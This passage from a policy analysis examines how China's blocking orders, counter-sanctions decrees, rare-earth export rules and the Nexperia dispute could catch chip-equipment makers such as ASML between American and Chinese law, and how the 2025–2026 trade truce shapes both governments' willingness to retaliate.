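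The ministry issued no such order for five years. On 24 April 2026 OFAC put Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian on its sanctions list, according to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time*. Eight days later the ministry forbade compliance with American sanctions on that refinery and four others, which Washington accuses of trading in Iranian oil. The order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to a note by the law firm Debevoise, *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). If OFAC blocked SMIC, a similar order could require ASML's subsidiary in Shanghai to ignore sanctions that its Dutch parent had good reason to obey.

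Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, Beijing can punish foreigners directly by freezing their property in China, refusing them visas and barring Chinese companies from dealing with them. Implementing rules from March 2025 specify that this property includes bank deposits, shares and intellectual property. Beijing has mostly used the law against American arms makers that sell to Taiwan. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) calls those sanctions largely symbolic because the companies do little business in China. Makers of chipmaking equipment do substantial business there, so the same sanctions would do them real harm.

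The closest precedent for China punishing a third-country company that complies is from October 2025, when Beijing sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for helping a U.S. investigation into China's shipping industry. Within a month, it suspended the sanctions for a year. Beijing had also sanctioned two Lithuanian banks in August 2025, but it did so because the EU had sanctioned two Chinese banks. The Lithuanian banks had not helped with any enforcement.

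In October 2025 the commerce ministry added TechInsights to the unreliable entity list. The Canadian company takes chips apart to study how they were made, and it had found a TSMC chip in a Huawei processor, a discovery that led BIS to restrict TSMC's sales in 2024. The ministry accused the companies it listed that day of offences that included helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. Chinese companies may no longer do business with TechInsights or send it data.

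The two decrees of April 2026 mostly organise and extend powers China had developed since 2020, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). Decree 834 covers foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies, with penalties that include trade restrictions and investment bans, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). The decree could probably apply to a toolmaker that stopped sending parts to a Chinese factory, whatever reason the toolmaker gave.

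Under Decree 835, the Ministry of Justice first decides whether a foreign measure is unlawful, partly by asking whether the foreign state has enough connection with the conduct it wants to control. An American claim over a Dutch machine because of one chip inside it could easily fail that test. Once the ministry announces that a measure is unlawful, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. The government can put foreign companies that take part on a "malicious entity list" and then fine them, seize their assets in China or ban their trade with the country, according to another law firm's note, CMS's *State Council Decree 835*.

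The ministry has made two announcements under the decree, both about EU investigations into foreign subsidies. The first, in May, concerned Nuctech, which makes security scanners. The second, in August, concerned the online retailer JD.com's planned takeover of the German company Ceconomy. CMS notes that Beijing objected to the EU's demands for information from inside China but did not try to stop the JD.com investigation itself. When CMS wrote, Beijing had not publicly put anyone on the malicious entity list.

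Beijing could raise the same objection if ASML's engineers had to report on their repairs to a foreign government, and it might block the reports even though Chinese factories would benefit from the repairs.

### The warning over Huawei's chips

In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated U.S. export controls, but it soon softened the wording. About a week after the warning, China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who enforced the American measures or helped to do so could face legal consequences under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In Chen's *China vows to use anti-sanctions law*, He Weiwen of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, says that earlier countermeasures targeted specific American companies, whereas this threat included third parties.

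Malaysia showed how easily a third country could be caught between the two governments. On 19 May a deputy minister announced that a local company would install thousands of Ascend processors, and the next day her office withdrew the remarks without explanation. If a Malaysian company had cancelled an Ascend order because of the BIS warning, Beijing could have accused it of helping to enforce an American measure. But the accusation would have been hard to prove, because the company could have said that it preferred Nvidia's chips.

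Beijing does not appear to have punished anyone over the Ascend warning. It is also not known to have punished Malaysia for requiring permits that July for exports of American AI chips, although Asia Times reported that a Chinese columnist had accused Malaysia of "snitching" and reminded it of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

### Rare earths and the American method

Rare earths are 17 metals used in powerful magnets and many other industrial products. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, Beijing announced export rules that closely followed the American model.

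Beijing's version of the de minimis rule covered listed foreign-made products, mainly magnets and parts containing them. A company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship one between two foreign countries if controlled Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1% of its value. Take a motor assembly for a lithography machine that costs $500,000:

$$\$500{,}000 \times 0.1\% = \$500$$

So $500 of Chinese material would have been enough to bring the assembly under China's rules. Under the usual American threshold of 25%, the same assembly could contain up to $125,000 of controlled U.S. content before it became subject to the EAR. The Chinese rules would also have covered rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese processing technology, a counterpart to the U.S. foreign direct product rule. Beijing said it would decide case by case on shipments for making advanced chips or chipmaking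 equipment, which would have given it some influence over what ASML could build for Intel and TSMC.

The provisions on foreign-made goods never took effect. Beijing suspended the October rules for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Separate rules from April 2025 remain in force and require exporters in China to get a licence for each shipment of seven other rare earths, whatever its destination. One is yttrium, which toolmakers use to protect the inside of etching machines. Beijing could therefore slow deliveries to a foreign toolmaker now, without reviving the October rules or publicly accusing the company of anything.

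Beijing also still uses one part of the American method, applying its export controls to people in other countries. When it barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies in June 2026, it also forbade people in any country to transfer dual-use goods from China to those companies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build a supply of rare earths outside China.

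### How the Nexperia dispute reached carmakers

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the planned Affiliates Rule. BIS issued the rule on 29 September, and the next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over Nexperia's major decisions. It said it was acting because of serious management failings, not American pressure.

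On 4 October Beijing banned exports of Nexperia's products from China, where the company finished about 70% of its chips. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico later that month and cut output in the United States and Canada. The missing chips often cost only a few cents, but carmakers can't quickly replace them because they have to test another supplier's chips first. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters then stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese factory, and the Chinese managers told their staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands.

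Beijing began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the two halves of Nexperia kept fighting over control of the company.

China's ban on Nexperia exports shows how Beijing could respond to a Dutch decision to restrict ASML. The ban did not punish Nexperia for obeying U.S. export rules, since the company had not cut off any Chinese customer. But Beijing could use the same method against the Dutch decision, leaving lithography alone and restricting a cheap product that German or Japanese carmakers need. Those carmakers would then have a strong reason to lobby their governments against the American controls. The method also has a drawback for China, because customers who have lost their supply once will look for a second supplier.

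### A toolmaker under both laws

Suppose the MATCH Act becomes law, the Netherlands misses the deadline, and BIS requires a licence for anyone who services machines at SMIC. Suppose Beijing then declares the requirement unlawful under Decree 835.

If ASML obeyed Washington and stopped servicing SMIC's machines, SMIC could sue it in a Chinese court for the output lost while the machines stood idle. Beijing could also put ASML on the malicious entity list, which would endanger all of its roughly €9 billion in annual sales in China. But a complete ban would deprive Chinese factories of the only good immersion machines they can still buy in quantity. Beijing therefore has much the same difficulty threatening ASML as Washington does, because its own chipmakers need the company. Fines, court damages and slow rare-earth licences are more likely than a ban.

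Tokyo Electron is more vulnerable than ASML because it is easier to replace, both in China and elsewhere. This makes both governments' threats against it more credible.

If ASML obeyed Beijing and kept servicing SMIC's machines, it would risk American fines and the loss of its light sources from San Diego. It would almost certainly choose the United States over China, as most European companies did when they had to choose between the United States and Iran.

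ASML could split its business and leave the work to its Chinese subsidiary. This would not satisfy Washington, because the subsidiary would need an American licence too. It would not fully protect ASML in China either, since penalties under Decree 835 can extend to companies that a listed company controls or helps to run. ASML could sell the subsidiary to a Chinese owner, but the buyer would acquire its trained engineers and some of its know-how, which Washington wants to prevent. Nexperia's experience suggests that the subsidiary might also stop cooperating before any sale.

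ASML could ask both Washington and Beijing for permission. BIS could license basic repairs but refuse upgrades, and Beijing could let ASML comply with the refusals. This would be the best outcome for ASML, and neither government would have to give up its legal position. However, only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption under Decree 835, according to the text in Xinhua's *Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). ASML's Chinese subsidiary could apply, but its Dutch parent apparently could not. CMS found no public example of such an exemption, so ASML would have little idea how long a decision would take or what evidence it needed.

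ASML might comply with Washington and say as little as possible about why. It has more orders than it can fill, so it could blame delays on a shortage of parts or engineers. That would make it harder for SMIC to prove a case under Decree 835, though perhaps not under Decree 834.

ASML's locally hired engineers could also be barred from leaving China. China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 three U.S. agencies warned American companies about six Chinese decrees, and said that China could impose exit bans on citizens who broke its export-control or technology-transfer rules. The agencies also said that American companies "should not have to choose" between obeying U.S. law and protecting themselves from Chinese retaliation. The Dutch government could make a similar complaint about the choice that the MATCH Act would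 force on ASML.

China's commerce ministry replied that the decrees were defensive and that companies obeying Chinese law had nothing to worry about (Xinhua, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026). That assurance does little to help a company that can obey Chinese law only by breaking American law.

### The truce and American willingness to act

Trump and Xi agreed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In September 2026 the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027 while they explored a larger deal. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs*, lists most of the measures that they have suspended:

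| Government | Suspended measure | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 |
| United States | Port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping | 9 January 2027 |
| China | October 2025 rules on rare earths and battery materials | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Export bans on 16 American organisations, and limits on 11 on the unreliable entity list | 10 January 2027 |
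| China | Extra 24% tariff on American goods | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Curbs on critical minerals bound for the United States | 27 January 2027 |

China has extended its suspension of critical mineral export restrictions on the US until January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The measures against the 27 American organisations are only partly suspended, because Chinese companies still have to apply for permission to deal with them. The ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements.

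The Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that retaliation can change American policy. Washington agreed to suspend the rule a month after issuing it and three weeks after Beijing announced the rare-earth rules. The Affiliates Rule would have restricted thousands of Chinese companies at once, and Beijing's response threatened American carmakers and arms makers within weeks.

Fear of Chinese retaliation has not stopped Washington from adopting narrower measures. BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to do what was necessary, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). But on 24 November Beijing extended the suspension of its curbs on critical minerals. It has continued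 to impose narrow measures of its own, such as the August ban on dealings with seven American organisations described in CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. Both governments seem willing to tolerate limited new restrictions while the broadest ones stay suspended.

Beijing would probably tolerate penalties on a Malaysian reseller. It has kept hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s out of the mainland, so it has little reason to endanger the truce for someone who smuggles them in. Blocking SMIC or a large Chinese bank would be much more likely to end the truce.

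The timing of the MATCH Act favours Beijing. If the president signed the act in late December, its first controls on Dutch machines would still be about eight months away, but Beijing could bring back the October rare-earth rules on 10 January by letting their suspension expire. The administration would then have a reason to accept weak Dutch controls as equivalent. However, BIS could let the Affiliates Rule return on the same day, so ending the truce would also hurt Beijing.

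Beijing could instead retaliate against the Netherlands and leave the truce with Washington intact. American officials might find that easier to accept than a magnet shortage in Detroit, but it would make the Dutch less willing to cooperate. Washington could reduce the risk by promising allies a share of its own rare-earth supplies if China cut them off. It would have to do so before the deadline for the allies' controls, because factories would run out of magnets before new mines could open.
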